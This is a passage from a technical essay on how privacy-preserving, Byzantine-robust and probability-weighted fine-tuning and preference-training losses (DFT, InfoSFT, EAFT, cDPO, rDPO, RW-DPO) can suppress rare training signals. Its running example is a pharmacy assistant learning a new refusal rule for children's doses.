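Clipping alone gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, and so did noise alone. Accuracy fell mainly when the two were combined, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain through the gradients. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network needed large corrections from them. Without privacy, the average gradient for 8s began at a length of 12, against less than 3 for common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 removed that difference, and the added noise was then large enough to obscure what remained. Under private training, the gradient for 8s was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, so the network was far from having learned them, and more training did not close the gap.

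The loss of accuracy came from the way private training achieves its privacy guarantee. The guarantee itself did not require the loss, because at the network's ε of 6.23, the bound is far too loose to prevent the network from learning a digit from 500 images.

With only 50 images of the digit in the training data, the private network could not learn it with ε below 10. Fifty images are about 0.1% of the data and 500 are about 0.9%, so the pharmacy's refusals, at 0.2%, fall in between. The comparison is rough because the small network starts with no ability to recognize digits, whereas a language model may already be able to refuse requests.

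Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps in larger tasks. Private training reduced accuracy more for 500 darker-skinned faces than for 29,500 lighter-skinned ones, and more for 1,000 tweets in African-American English than for 60,000 in standard American English. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model recognized reptiles well in a dataset of wildlife photographs even though they were fairly rare.

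The researchers also trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The private and ordinary models had nearly the same overall accuracy, about 18%, but the private models used a narrower vocabulary. The private models did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with extremely small vocabularies. Common words account for most correct predictions, so the change barely affected overall accuracy.

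### Averaging across hospitals

In federated learning, several institutions train one model without pooling their data. Each computes an update to the model from its own records and sends it to a central server, which averages the updates. One faulty or malicious institution could ruin an ordinary average, so researchers have proposed robust averaging rules. A contributor that may send anything is called "Byzantine".

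Robust rules can lose accuracy even when every contributor is honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) divided MNIST among 20 contributors, with each successive digit rarer than the one before. When every contributor had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy. When contributors had different digits, ordinary averaging still reached 98.8%, but three robust rules fell to between 80% and 90%.

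Those three had learned only the two or three most common digits and ignored the other seven or eight. Their accuracy still stayed above 80%, which would look acceptable in many applications, because the common digits dominated the data.

Hospitals offer a more realistic test because they differ in size and in the patients they treat. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) compared eight averaging rules on three medical datasets: heart-disease data from four hospitals, breast-cancer data from six regions and skin-lesion data from six centres. Malkani measured each institution's influence relative to an equal share, so 0.5 means half an equal share.

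The table covers runs in which all institutions were honest but the server guarded against one attacker. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the updates separately for each model parameter. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from a reference point, then averages the updates. Scores for heart disease and skin lesions are accuracies in percent, with each type of lesion weighted equally. For breast cancer, the score is the percentage of patient pairs whose risks the model ranks correctly.

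| Data and rule | Average | Worst-served institution | Least influential institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, ordinary average | 70.9 | 66.6 | – |
| Heart, coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 69.8 | Switzerland, 0.49 |
| Heart, geometric median | 70.1 | 65.8 | Switzerland, 0.66 |
| Heart, centred clipping | 73.4 | 70.7 | Switzerland, 0.64 |
| Breast, ordinary average | 82.0 | 64.3 | – |
| Breast, coordinate-wise median | 79.2 | 65.6 | South, 0.64 |
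| Breast, geometric median | 79.7 | 64.4 | West, 0.40 |
| Breast, centred clipping | 81.9 | 64.3 | West, 0.87 |
| Skin, ordinary average | 49.6 | 43.8 | – |
| Skin, coordinate-wise median | 44.3 | 37.1 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Skin, geometric median | 44.2 | 37.8 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
| Skin, centred clipping | 49.4 | 43.5 | Centre 0, 0.83 |

These rules gave the least influence to institutions whose updates lay far from the rest. In the heart data, that was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients. In the skin data, it was Centre 0, which held 53% of the training images. A large contributor can therefore lose influence if its data are unusual, and small size alone does not cause the loss. The smallest skin centre benefited from Centre 0's reduced influence, with its accuracy rising from 76.6% under ordinary averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

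Less influence did not always mean lower accuracy either. The coordinate-wise median halved Switzerland's influence, yet the lowest accuracy at any heart hospital was 69.8%, compared with 66.6% under ordinary averaging. Apparently, what the other hospitals had learned worked well enough for Swiss patients. A pharmacy rule taught by only one branch would not have that advantage, because the other branches' data would contain no evidence of it.

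Weighting the hospitals by size produced the largest losses. A weighted median always follows a contributor that holds more than half of the weight, so Centre 0 alone determined the skin model. Replacing the weighted average with a weighted median lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% at Centre 1 and from 48.8% to 33.5% at Centre 4. For heart disease, Switzerland had no influence under the weighted median, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a weighted average.

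The robust rules protected against faults in two of the three datasets. When one institution sent bad updates, the score with ordinary averaging fell by 8.8 points for breast cancer and 9.4 for skin lesions. With robust rules, it fell by 1.5 to 2.9 points for breast cancer and 2.2 to 5.5 for skin lesions. For heart disease, the unweighted robust rules scored about the same as ordinary averaging.

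Malkani also separated the harm done by an attack from the harm of losing the attacker's honest data. When Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, sent bad updates, accuracy under the coordinate-wise median fell by about 19 points. Accuracy fell just as much in a control run that left Cleveland out. The median had therefore blocked the attack almost perfectly, and the whole drop came from losing Cleveland's patient data.

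All of these models were linear, and some groups were very small. Switzerland had only 16 test patients, and the breast-cancer test sets included 32 deaths in total, so the figures for single institutions are less certain than the pattern across datasets.

### Bucketing as a reply

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a fix that works with existing robust rules. At each step, the server randomly sorts the updates into buckets of *s*, averages each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages resemble one another more than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to reject an unusual contributor. They proved that the expected squared difference between honest buckets is smaller by a factor of *s*. But one faulty contributor corrupts a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can grow by the same factor.

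Suppose 18 contributors send an update of 0 and two send 10. The average is 1, but the median is 0, so the two updates of 10 don't affect the median. Grouping the updates into random buckets of two and taking the median of the bucket averages still gives 0, because at most two of the ten averages differ from 0. With buckets of five, the two unusual contributors land in different buckets 79% of the time. The four averages are then 2, 2, 0 and 0, and their median is 1, the same as the ordinary average.

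But if the two contributors are faulty and send 1,000, the same arithmetic gives a median of 100. If bucketing lets two honest dissenters affect the result, it lets two attackers do so too. This is the stability argument again, and no choice of bucket size avoids it. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, find a related limit for robust averaging in general. Their guarantee includes an error that remains however long training lasts and that grows with the differences between honest contributors.

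Bucketing also needs many contributors. Malkani notes that the number of buckets must be more than twice the number of attackers, which is impossible with four hospitals. With six hospitals and one attacker, bucketing leaves only three buckets.

Centred clipping needs no buckets, and it did well in both studies. It kept 98.8% accuracy on the unevenly divided digits, where the other three robust rules failed on most of the classes. Across the hospitals, it stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary averaging for breast cancer and skin lesions and beat it by 2.5 points for heart disease. It reduces the influence of an unusual update without discarding it, so a contributor that sends the same unusual update at every step can still move the model.

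## Experiments with language-model fine-tuning

The classifiers learned rare digits and animals largely from scratch. A language model already has strong tendencies when fine-tuning begins, and it may already give most of a training answer a high probability. Several recent methods use these probabilities to decide how much each word fragment of an answer should count. These methods have raised scores in mathematics and programming, sometimes by a lot, but they give little weight to improbable fragments, which a new rule may depend on.

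### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Many of these methods build on Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*. DFT multiplies each fragment's NLL by the probability *p* that the model currently gives that fragment:

L = −w ln p, with w = p

Training treats *w* as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient with respect to a token's own logit has magnitude p(1 − p), the same as in the earlier family of losses at *a* = 1.

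Wu and his co-authors were trying to fix a problem they saw in ordinary SFT, not to tolerate wrong labels. They rewrote the SFT gradient as a reinforcement-learning gradient with a reward for producing the recorded answer. That reward is 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the answer, so it is 1,000 at a probability of 0.001 and about 1.1 at 0.9. They argue that such uneven rewards make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare examples. Multiplying by *p* makes every reward equal to 1.

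They tested this on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Ordinary SFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks from 21.3% to 23.6%, and DFT raised it to 37.2%. The other four models also gained more from DFT. When they instead weighted each answer by the probability of its whole text, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve, scoring 15.8% compared with 15.9% before training. Whole solutions are so improbable that their weights were close to zero.

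DFT did worse than SFT on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions, and add that it may not suit hard examples or subjects under-represented in the training data.

At least one company, Writer, has used DFT in a large commercial model. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how Writer fine-tuned an open model with 744 billion parameters to work with software tools. The team chose DFT's weighting to focus learning on fragments the model was already confident about and to play down noise. They also added a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Their data pipeline kept refusals out of the training set by scoring them as zero, the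 same as wrong answers.

The penalty could make a new rule even harder to learn. Du and colleagues compute it only on the recorded fragments. If the frozen copy gives a fragment probability p₀, the penalty is 0.1(p₀/p − 1 − ln(p₀/p)), and the net pull on the fragment's logit is

(1 − p)(p − 0.1(1 − p₀/p))

For a refusal that starts at a probability of 0.001, this reaches zero at 0.00101, so the refusal stalls almost where it began. The same happens to any fragment that starts below 0.025. A penalty of the same strength computed over all possible fragments would let the probability rise to about 0.90. These figures treat the fragment in isolation. In a real model, training on related fragments might raise its probability past the point where it stalls.

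### When the model already knows the subject

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues compared NLL with the loss 1 − *p*, which has the same gradient as DFT. They measured how well a model already knew the subject by the average probability it gave to the training fragments before fine-tuning. The scores below are percentages.

| Task and model | Average probability | Before training | NLL | 1 − *p* |
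|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

In mathematics, the gain came from giving less weight to improbable fragments. NLL scored 38.2% when it left out every fragment with a probability below 0.2, even better than 1 − *p*. In a smaller model, the least probable tenth of the fragments accounted for most of the harm from NLL. Li and his co-authors conclude that such fragments act mainly as noise for a model that is strong in the subject.

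In the puzzles, the model had to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Training Qwen2.5-7B with 1 − *p* lowered the similarity of its answers to the correct ones from 44.9 to 10.2, on a scale where 100 is identical, whereas NLL raised it to 82.5. Only this model showed a clear contrast in exact answers, because the other three solved at most 1.3% of the puzzles even with NLL. But NLL also did better in a more practical test on seven languages with little training data, including Swahili and Nepali. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 7.7% to 16.2%, compared with 13.3% for 1 − *p*.

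Li and colleagues also fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 general instructions and compared the models' answers in pairs. The model trained with 1 − *p* won 41.0% of the comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This fits the idea that larger models benefit more from relying on their own predictions, although the learning rate also fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ as model size increased. If the trend holds, developers of the most capable models will have the most reason to use such losses.

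In a test by Li's team, training with 1 − *p* preserved accuracy much better than NLL training when some labels were wrong. With the original labels, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% on a set of science questions after NLL training and 93.4% after training with 1 − *p*. After the team changed some of the training labels, the scores were 27.0% and 91.6%. The NLL score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, which is a surprisingly large drop for what the team calls small amounts of noise.

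A model's prior knowledge of a subject does not guarantee that DFT will outperform SFT, even in mathematics. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from models that already followed instructions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rose from 43.8% to 66.5% with SFT but only to 55.3% with DFT, and two other models also did worse with DFT than with SFT.

Differences in how researchers score answers explain part of the disagreement. Wu's and Li's teams randomly sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem according to the model's probabilities. DFT makes a model almost deterministic, so random sampling causes fewer errors. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead had each model always pick the most probable next fragment. Under this method, Llama-3.1-8B solved 24.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, after SFT and 15.5% after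 DFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did better with DFT, solving 65.4% of the problems compared with 53.4% after SFT.

### A new rule in a familiar subject

Li's team suggests choosing a loss by measuring the model's probabilities on the target task. For the pharmacy, averaging those probabilities would lead to the wrong choice. The earlier refusal, with its first fragment at 0.001 and the rest at 0.8, averages 0.77 over 30 fragments. That is about the same as LLaMA-3.1-8B's average on mathematics, which suggests using 1 − *p*. But the first fragment decides whether the assistant refuses, and it is less probable than the average puzzle fragment.

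It is reasonable to expect 1 − *p* to fail on that fragment as it did on the puzzles, but this is an inference, since no direct test with refusals seems to exist. Li's mathematical analysis covers only a model that is strong on every input and one that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. An assistant that habitually states doses fits neither description, because it is confident but wrong under the company's new rule.

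There is good evidence that the opening of a refusal matters most. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a bound on how much the later fragments of a refusal can add to the gradient during SFT. The more predictably the starting model continues a refusal once it has begun, the smaller the bound. When those fragments are predictable, most of the training signal under NLL comes from the opening, where DFT's weight is smallest.

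In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens, or fragments of text, on which safe behaviour depends. They gave harmful questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had safety training, and recorded its answers. At each position in those answers, they compared its token probabilities with those of the base model, which has had no safety training. The 50 tokens whose probabilities differed most on average included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant".

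They then changed these fragments' logits in the base model. Before any change, the model gave harmful answers to 33.5% of the harmful prompts in a test set. Adding 5 to the logits, which multiplies a fragment's odds by about 150 relative to unchanged fragments, cut that share to 0.5%. Doing the same to random fragments gave 35.0%. Banning the 50 safety fragments raised the share to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% for banning random ones. A few fragments are therefore enough to trigger a safe answer, but the model still avoided harm in most cases when it could not use them.

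The method selects fragments to which the base model assigns a lower probability than the safety-trained model does. If a developer used DFT to teach the base model to refuse, these fragments would probably get less weight than the rest of the answer. DFT should cause less trouble for a model that already assigns high probability to the opening words of its refusals.

### The nearest tests

Sabbaghi's team ran the experiment that comes closest to teaching a model a new rule in a familiar subject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 mathematics solutions in which the reasoning was placed between two tags. Before this training, the model was good at mathematics but unlikely to begin an answer with the opening tag. SFT taught it the format and raised its score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 43.7% to 52.4%. DFT did not teach it the format, and the model's AMC score fell to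 38.1%.

All 70,000 examples had the tags, so the tags were improbable to the model but neither rare in the data nor contradicted by other examples. DFT still failed, so it seems unlikely to succeed with 20 refusals among 10,000 conversations if the model assigns them an equally low probability. The result depends on the training budget, since all the methods used the same small learning rate and at most two passes through the data. It also concerns a tag the model hardly ever used, whereas most assistants have already learned to refuse some requests.

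Diao's team describes the same conflict from the opposite side. They call a fragment a "confident conflict" if the model gives it a low probability and is confident about another. When they removed such fragments from training, the model almost stopped losing its general abilities. Their method, EAFT, multiplies each fragment's NLL by a weight, which is the entropy of the model's 20 most probable choices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model gives a dose a probability of 0.999 and a refusal 0.001, the refusal's weight is about 0.003. If the model considers 20 fragments equally probable, the weight is 1.

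EAFT worked as intended in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 1.0 point, compared with 4.6 for SFT, and the two methods had almost the same results in mathematics. But Diao and colleagues warn against using EAFT when the purpose of training is to override a belief, because it would treat the necessary updates as conflicts and suppress them. Teaching a model a rule that contradicts a confident habit is such a case.

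Ordinary SFT can teach refusals well. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reached average safety scores between 98.4% and 99.5% after SFT on any of three safety datasets. Its reasoning got worse, the kind of damage DFT and EAFT aim to prevent. Rewriting the training answers to resemble the model's own style reduced this damage and kept safety about as high or raised it. Rewriting makes an answer less surprising to the model without giving it less weight, so a developer may be able to teach a model a rule while preserving its abilities. However, these datasets were entirely about safety, so the experiments didn't test a few safety examples scattered among others.

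### Giving medium-confidence fragments the most weight

Sabbaghi's team objects that weighting by probability suppresses the behaviours a model has yet to learn. Their alternative, InfoSFT, multiplies a fragment's NLL by

w = p × (logit(0.93) − logit(p)), or 0 if this is negative

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant 0.93 is roughly the average probability that models give to the fragments of their own correct answers. For *p* = 0.001, the difference between the logits is 2.59 + 6.91 = 9.49, so the weight is 0.0095.

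| Probability | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0095 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

A refusal with probability 0.001 thus gets nearly ten times as much weight as under DFT, but less than a hundredth of its weight under SFT. In the single-logit model, the refusal takes about 122 units of time to reach a probability of 0.5, compared with 7.9 under NLL and 1,013 under DFT.

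InfoSFT may help a rare rule more than these weights suggest, because it gives no weight to fragments with a probability above 0.93. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's 20 refusals had a pull of 0.02 at *a* = 1, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary conversations. Under InfoSFT, the refusals have a pull of 0.19, and the ordinary conversations have none until training lowers the probability of their answers below 0.93.

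The formula comes from a theory of how to bring a model closest to an expert's behaviour for a given amount of change to the model. Ideally, the constant would be the expert's probability for each fragment, which a developer does not know. But even for an expert that refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000, the weight at 0.001 would be only 0.016. The formula trades closeness to the expert against change to the model, and a developer with a strict rule may be willing to accept more change.

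InfoSFT also failed to teach the tag format. Sabbaghi and colleagues got better results by using SFT for one pass and InfoSFT for the next. This scored 20.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 20.0% for two passes of SFT, a gap of less than one problem. On AMC, two passes of SFT scored higher, 52.4% against 50.9%. Starting with SFT resembles the hot start in Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation. For a rare rule, the SFT stage would have to last until the model had learned it.

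A method that runs after SFT can still undo a rule that SFT taught. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li and colleagues propose SCALE, which freezes the changes SFT made to a model and then learns how strongly to apply each one, or whether to reverse it, so as to make the model more certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 43.6% in mathematics, six points more than DFT. In their analysis of a case with two possible answers, increasing certainty favours whichever answer is already more likely. If SFT had raised the probability of the pharmacy's refusal from 0.001 to 0.4, SCALE would tend to lower it again, but if SFT had raised it to 0.6, SCALE would tend to raise it further.

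### Sharpening

As at *a* = 1 in the earlier calculation, the majority answer in each context eventually takes all of the probability under DFT. To trace how this happens, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, treat DFT as a series of steps and assume that each one reaches its optimum before the weights change. Let *d* be the share of training examples that give a certain answer in a certain context, and p₀ its probability before training. After *k* steps, the answer's probability is proportional to

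p₀ × d^k

If 20 conversations about children contain a refusal and 60 contain a dose, the odds of refusing fall by a factor of three at each step. If the odds start even, the probability of refusing is 0.4% after five steps.

Under the same formula, a model can learn a rule that most examples in the rule's own context follow. If 60 conversations about children contain refusals and 20 state a dose, a refusal that starts at a probability of 0.001 passes 0.5 at the seventh step. If all 80 contain refusals, one step is enough. Both results assume that the model treats children as a separate context and that training lasts long enough to complete the steps. Under DFT, even a single step is very long when the refusal has a probability of 0.001.

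In practice, improbable fragments may become even less probable instead of recovering. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and measured the probabilities it gave to unseen answers. Fragments that started with high probability moved close to certainty, while the least probable ones moved towards zero. Ordinary SFT had a milder version of the same effect. Hu and colleagues also found that DFT moved a model much further from its starting point than SFT did, even though people often choose DFT to change a model less.

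Wang and Salzmann's team recommends taking the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, so that training can't change them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by almost 15 percentage points. By Hu's analysis, an answer's final probability is then proportional to d × p₀, its share of the training examples times its starting probability, so the starting model's preference never fades. If 60 conversations about children contain refusals and 20 state a dose, a refusal that starts at 0.001 ends at 0.003, despite its three-to-one majority. If all the conversations contain refusals, the model eventually learns to refuse, but slowly, because the refusal's weight stays at 0.001. Reaching a probability of 0.5 takes about 7,900 units of time in the single-logit model, nearly eight times as long as under DFT. The *PriFT* paper acknowledges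 that in specialized subjects, weighting by the starting model's probability can suppress updates that the model needs.

Hu's method gives the frozen copy extra information before using it to compute the weights. The information is the correct final answer for mathematics problems and a description of the approach for programming. A developer could perhaps give the copy a written rule instead. Suppose the rule were that children's doses are a matter for the pharmacist, and the pharmacy's model then gave a refusal a probability of 0.9. The refusal would have a weight of 0.9 in training and would reach a probability of 0.5 in 8.8 units of time. Hu's team tested the method only on mathematics and code, so whether it works for such a rule is unknown.

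## Robust preference training on safety data

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model one answer to imitate for each input. Much safety training instead uses preference pairs, each with two answers to the same input and a label marking the better one. To teach a rule this way, a developer might pair a refusal with an answer that breaks the rule and label the refusal as better. Annotators sometimes pick the wrong answer, so even this deliberate label can look like an error.

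### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the current model with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let y⁺ be the preferred answer to an input *x* and y⁻ the rejected one. If π is the probability the current model gives an answer and π₀ the probability the frozen copy gives it, the pair's margin is

m = β [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

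The margin is positive if training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The constant β sets the scale, and 0.1 is a common value. DPO converts the margin into a probability that a person would prefer y⁺,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and minimizes −ln *q*. Each pair pulls its own margin upwards with strength 1 − *q*, the same rule as for the NLL with *q* in place of *p*.

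Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.69 and a pull of 0.5. A refusal with a probability of 0.001 therefore starts out no more surprising than any other preferred answer. It becomes surprising only if training on other pairs shifts the model toward the rejected answer. For example, if the pharmacy's ordinary pairs teach the model to prefer answers that state a dose, no matter who is asking, the margins of the refusal pairs turn negative and their losses rise.

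DPO counts any positive margin as a correct ranking, but the assistant can still state a dose more often than it refuses. Suppose it can only state a dose or refuse, and its probability of refusing starts at 0.001. To make the two equally likely, training must multiply the odds of refusing by about 1,000. At β = 0.1, that corresponds to a margin of 0.69 and a *q* of 0.67. At any smaller positive margin, the assistant still usually states a dose.

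### Flipped labels and consistent minorities

The standard noise model assumes that each true preference is flipped in the recorded data with a fixed probability ε below one half, independently of the others. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a second model, in which flips are more common when the two answers are close in quality.

Under the fixed-rate model, a learner can calculate how likely a label is to be wrong. If it gives the recorded preference a probability *q* of being the true one, the probability of a flip is

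ε(1 − q) / [(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]

With ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, this is 92%. If a learner already preferred giving doses to everyone and judged the pharmacy's 20 refusal pairs one at a time, it would classify each as a probable mistake. Grouping the pairs by age would reverse that result, as it did for the pharmacy's conversations.

Grouping doesn't help when refusals are the minority in their group. Suppose 80 pairs concern children, with 20 labels preferring the refusal and 60 preferring the dose, and the noise model assumes that all 80 pairs share one true preference. Then either the 20 labels are flipped or the 60 are. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the first explanation is about 10³⁸ times more likely. The noise model doesn't include the correct explanation, which is that the company changed its policy and the 60 labels are out of date.

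Ordinary DPO already trains strongly against such a minority. It settles at *q* = 0.25 for the refusal, just as SFT settles at a refusal probability of 0.25. But in DPO that *q* corresponds to a margin of −1.1, which at β = 0.1 means the odds of refusing have fallen from their starting value by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Real training runs usually stop well before this point, but they move towards it.

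### Corrected losses

Two of the best-known robust variants change the loss in the same way for every pair. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing for preferences. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking and Representation-based Reward Modeling* (2025) gives its loss as

(1 − ε) × (loss on the pair) + ε × (loss on the reversed pair)

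The target for *q* is then 1 − ε instead of 1.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), instead applies the kind of loss correction that Liu examined to preference pairs. Let ℓ be the loss on a correctly labelled pair and ℓ′ the loss on the same pair reversed. The recorded pair has loss ℓ with probability 1 − ε and ℓ′ with probability ε. The aim is to find numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* times the loss on the recorded pair, minus *b* times the loss on its reverse, averages out to ℓ:

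(1 − ε)(aℓ − bℓ′) + ε(aℓ′ − bℓ) = ℓ

Matching the terms in ℓ and ℓ′ gives (1 − ε)a − εb = 1 and εa = (1 − ε)b. The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = ε/(1 − 2ε), so the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε) × (loss on the pair) − ε × (loss on the reversed pair)] / (1 − 2ε)

The correction holds only on average, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) notes. It does not identify which pairs are wrong.

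Differentiating each loss gives its pull, which is 1 − *q* for DPO, 1 − ε − *q* for cDPO, and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − *q* for rDPO. The table uses ε = 0.1. Its last column shows where training settles when 60 pairs about children conflict with the 20 refusals.

| Loss | Pull at *q* = 0.1 | Pull at *q* = 0.9 | Final *q* for the outvoted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| cDPO | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
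| rDPO | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

rDPO strengthens the pull of a pair that contradicts the others, but it adds the same 0.125 to every pair, so the 60 dosage pairs gain 7.5 in total and the 20 refusals gain only 2.5. At ε = 0.25, the refusals' *q* falls to zero because flips at that rate would account for the entire minority. cDPO moves *q* towards one half, but never past it. If no pairs contradict the refusals, neither loss prevents the model from learning them, and rDPO makes it learn them faster.

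### Reweighting and capping

Other methods respond to individual pairs. Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie et al., 2025), weights each pair in proportion to q^(1/β′), where β′ is an adjustable constant. At β′ = 1, the pull is proportional to q(1 − q), as in DFT but with *q* in place of *p*. A refusal at *q* = 0.1 then pulls no harder than a familiar pair at 0.9, whereas under DPO it pulls nine times as hard. If 60 pairs outweigh the refusals, the refusals' *q* goes to zero. Unlike DFT, Dr. DPO starts every pair at *q* = 0.5, so it doesn't penalize a refusal for being improbable at the outset, only for falling behind during training.

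*PORT* reweights individual tokens. It ranks the tokens in a batch by probability and treats a rejected token that ranks far above the preferred token in the same position as a sign of noise. This pattern also appears when the preferred response opens with a new refusal and the rejected one opens with the model's habitual answer. The underlying theory gives less weight to tokens that have a large gradient and are likely to have flipped preference labels, because errors there do the most damage.

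In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each pair a reliability *w*, the probability that its label matches the true preference. At *w* = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 the model trains on the opposite preference. The method, RW-DPO, starts with an ordinary DPO fit and lowers *w* only for pairs with clearly negative margins. Suppose one of the pharmacy's refusals has a margin of −2 when the typical spread of margins is 1. At the settings Luo and colleagues used for a language model, *w* drops to 0.66 on the first pass, which cuts the refusal's pull from 0.88 to 0.09.

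Luo's team tested it on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, after randomly flipping some of the labels. They fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and used a reward model to compare its answers on 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes the loss on each pair with the loss on the reversed pair, based on how likely it seems that the label was flipped.

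| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO still beat DPO trained on the original labels. rDPO recovered part of the performance lost to the flipped labels and cDPO recovered none, although both were given the true flip rate.

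The gains don't depend much on finding the flipped pairs, however. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly across flipped and correct pairs, yet it did as well as RW-DPO. RW-DPO targeted flipped pairs better, but it flagged only 30–31% of them, along with 11–13% of the correct pairs. At a flip rate of 10%, that is about 600 flipped pairs and at least 1,900 correct ones. Luo and colleagues don't report what the flagged correct pairs had in common. If they were a random sample, flagging them did little harm, but if they included most of the pairs that taught some unusual preference, the harm would hardly show in the average win rate.

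Luo's team proved that some of this confusion is unavoidable. When flips and correct labels are equally likely, even a learner that knows the true margin *d* misjudges a single label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), or 12% at a margin of 2. In their simulations, when only clear-cut comparisons were flipped, RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other labels. When the flips depended on a feature of the input, RW-DPO barely improved the estimated preference direction. Its angular error was 0.566, compared with 0.591 for DPO and 0.153 with correct labels. They note that such flips, even when they are a minority, can pull the initial DPO fit towards the wrong preference, and that RW-DPO then stays near that fit.

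Winsorized DPO limits the largest losses. Winsorizing is a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit, such as recording every temperature above 20 degrees as 20. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, describe the current version, which they renamed. It acts on a pair in two ways:

- **Magnitude:** a soft cap reduces the contribution of the highest losses in a batch. Unlike a hard cap, which would remove a pair's pull entirely, it is meant to keep useful gradients from hard examples.
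- **Direction:** if a pair conflicts with the preference emerging from the rest of the training, the method mixes in some of the loss on the reversed pair, as cDPO does for all pairs. It does this for a limited number of pairs and only after a warm-up.

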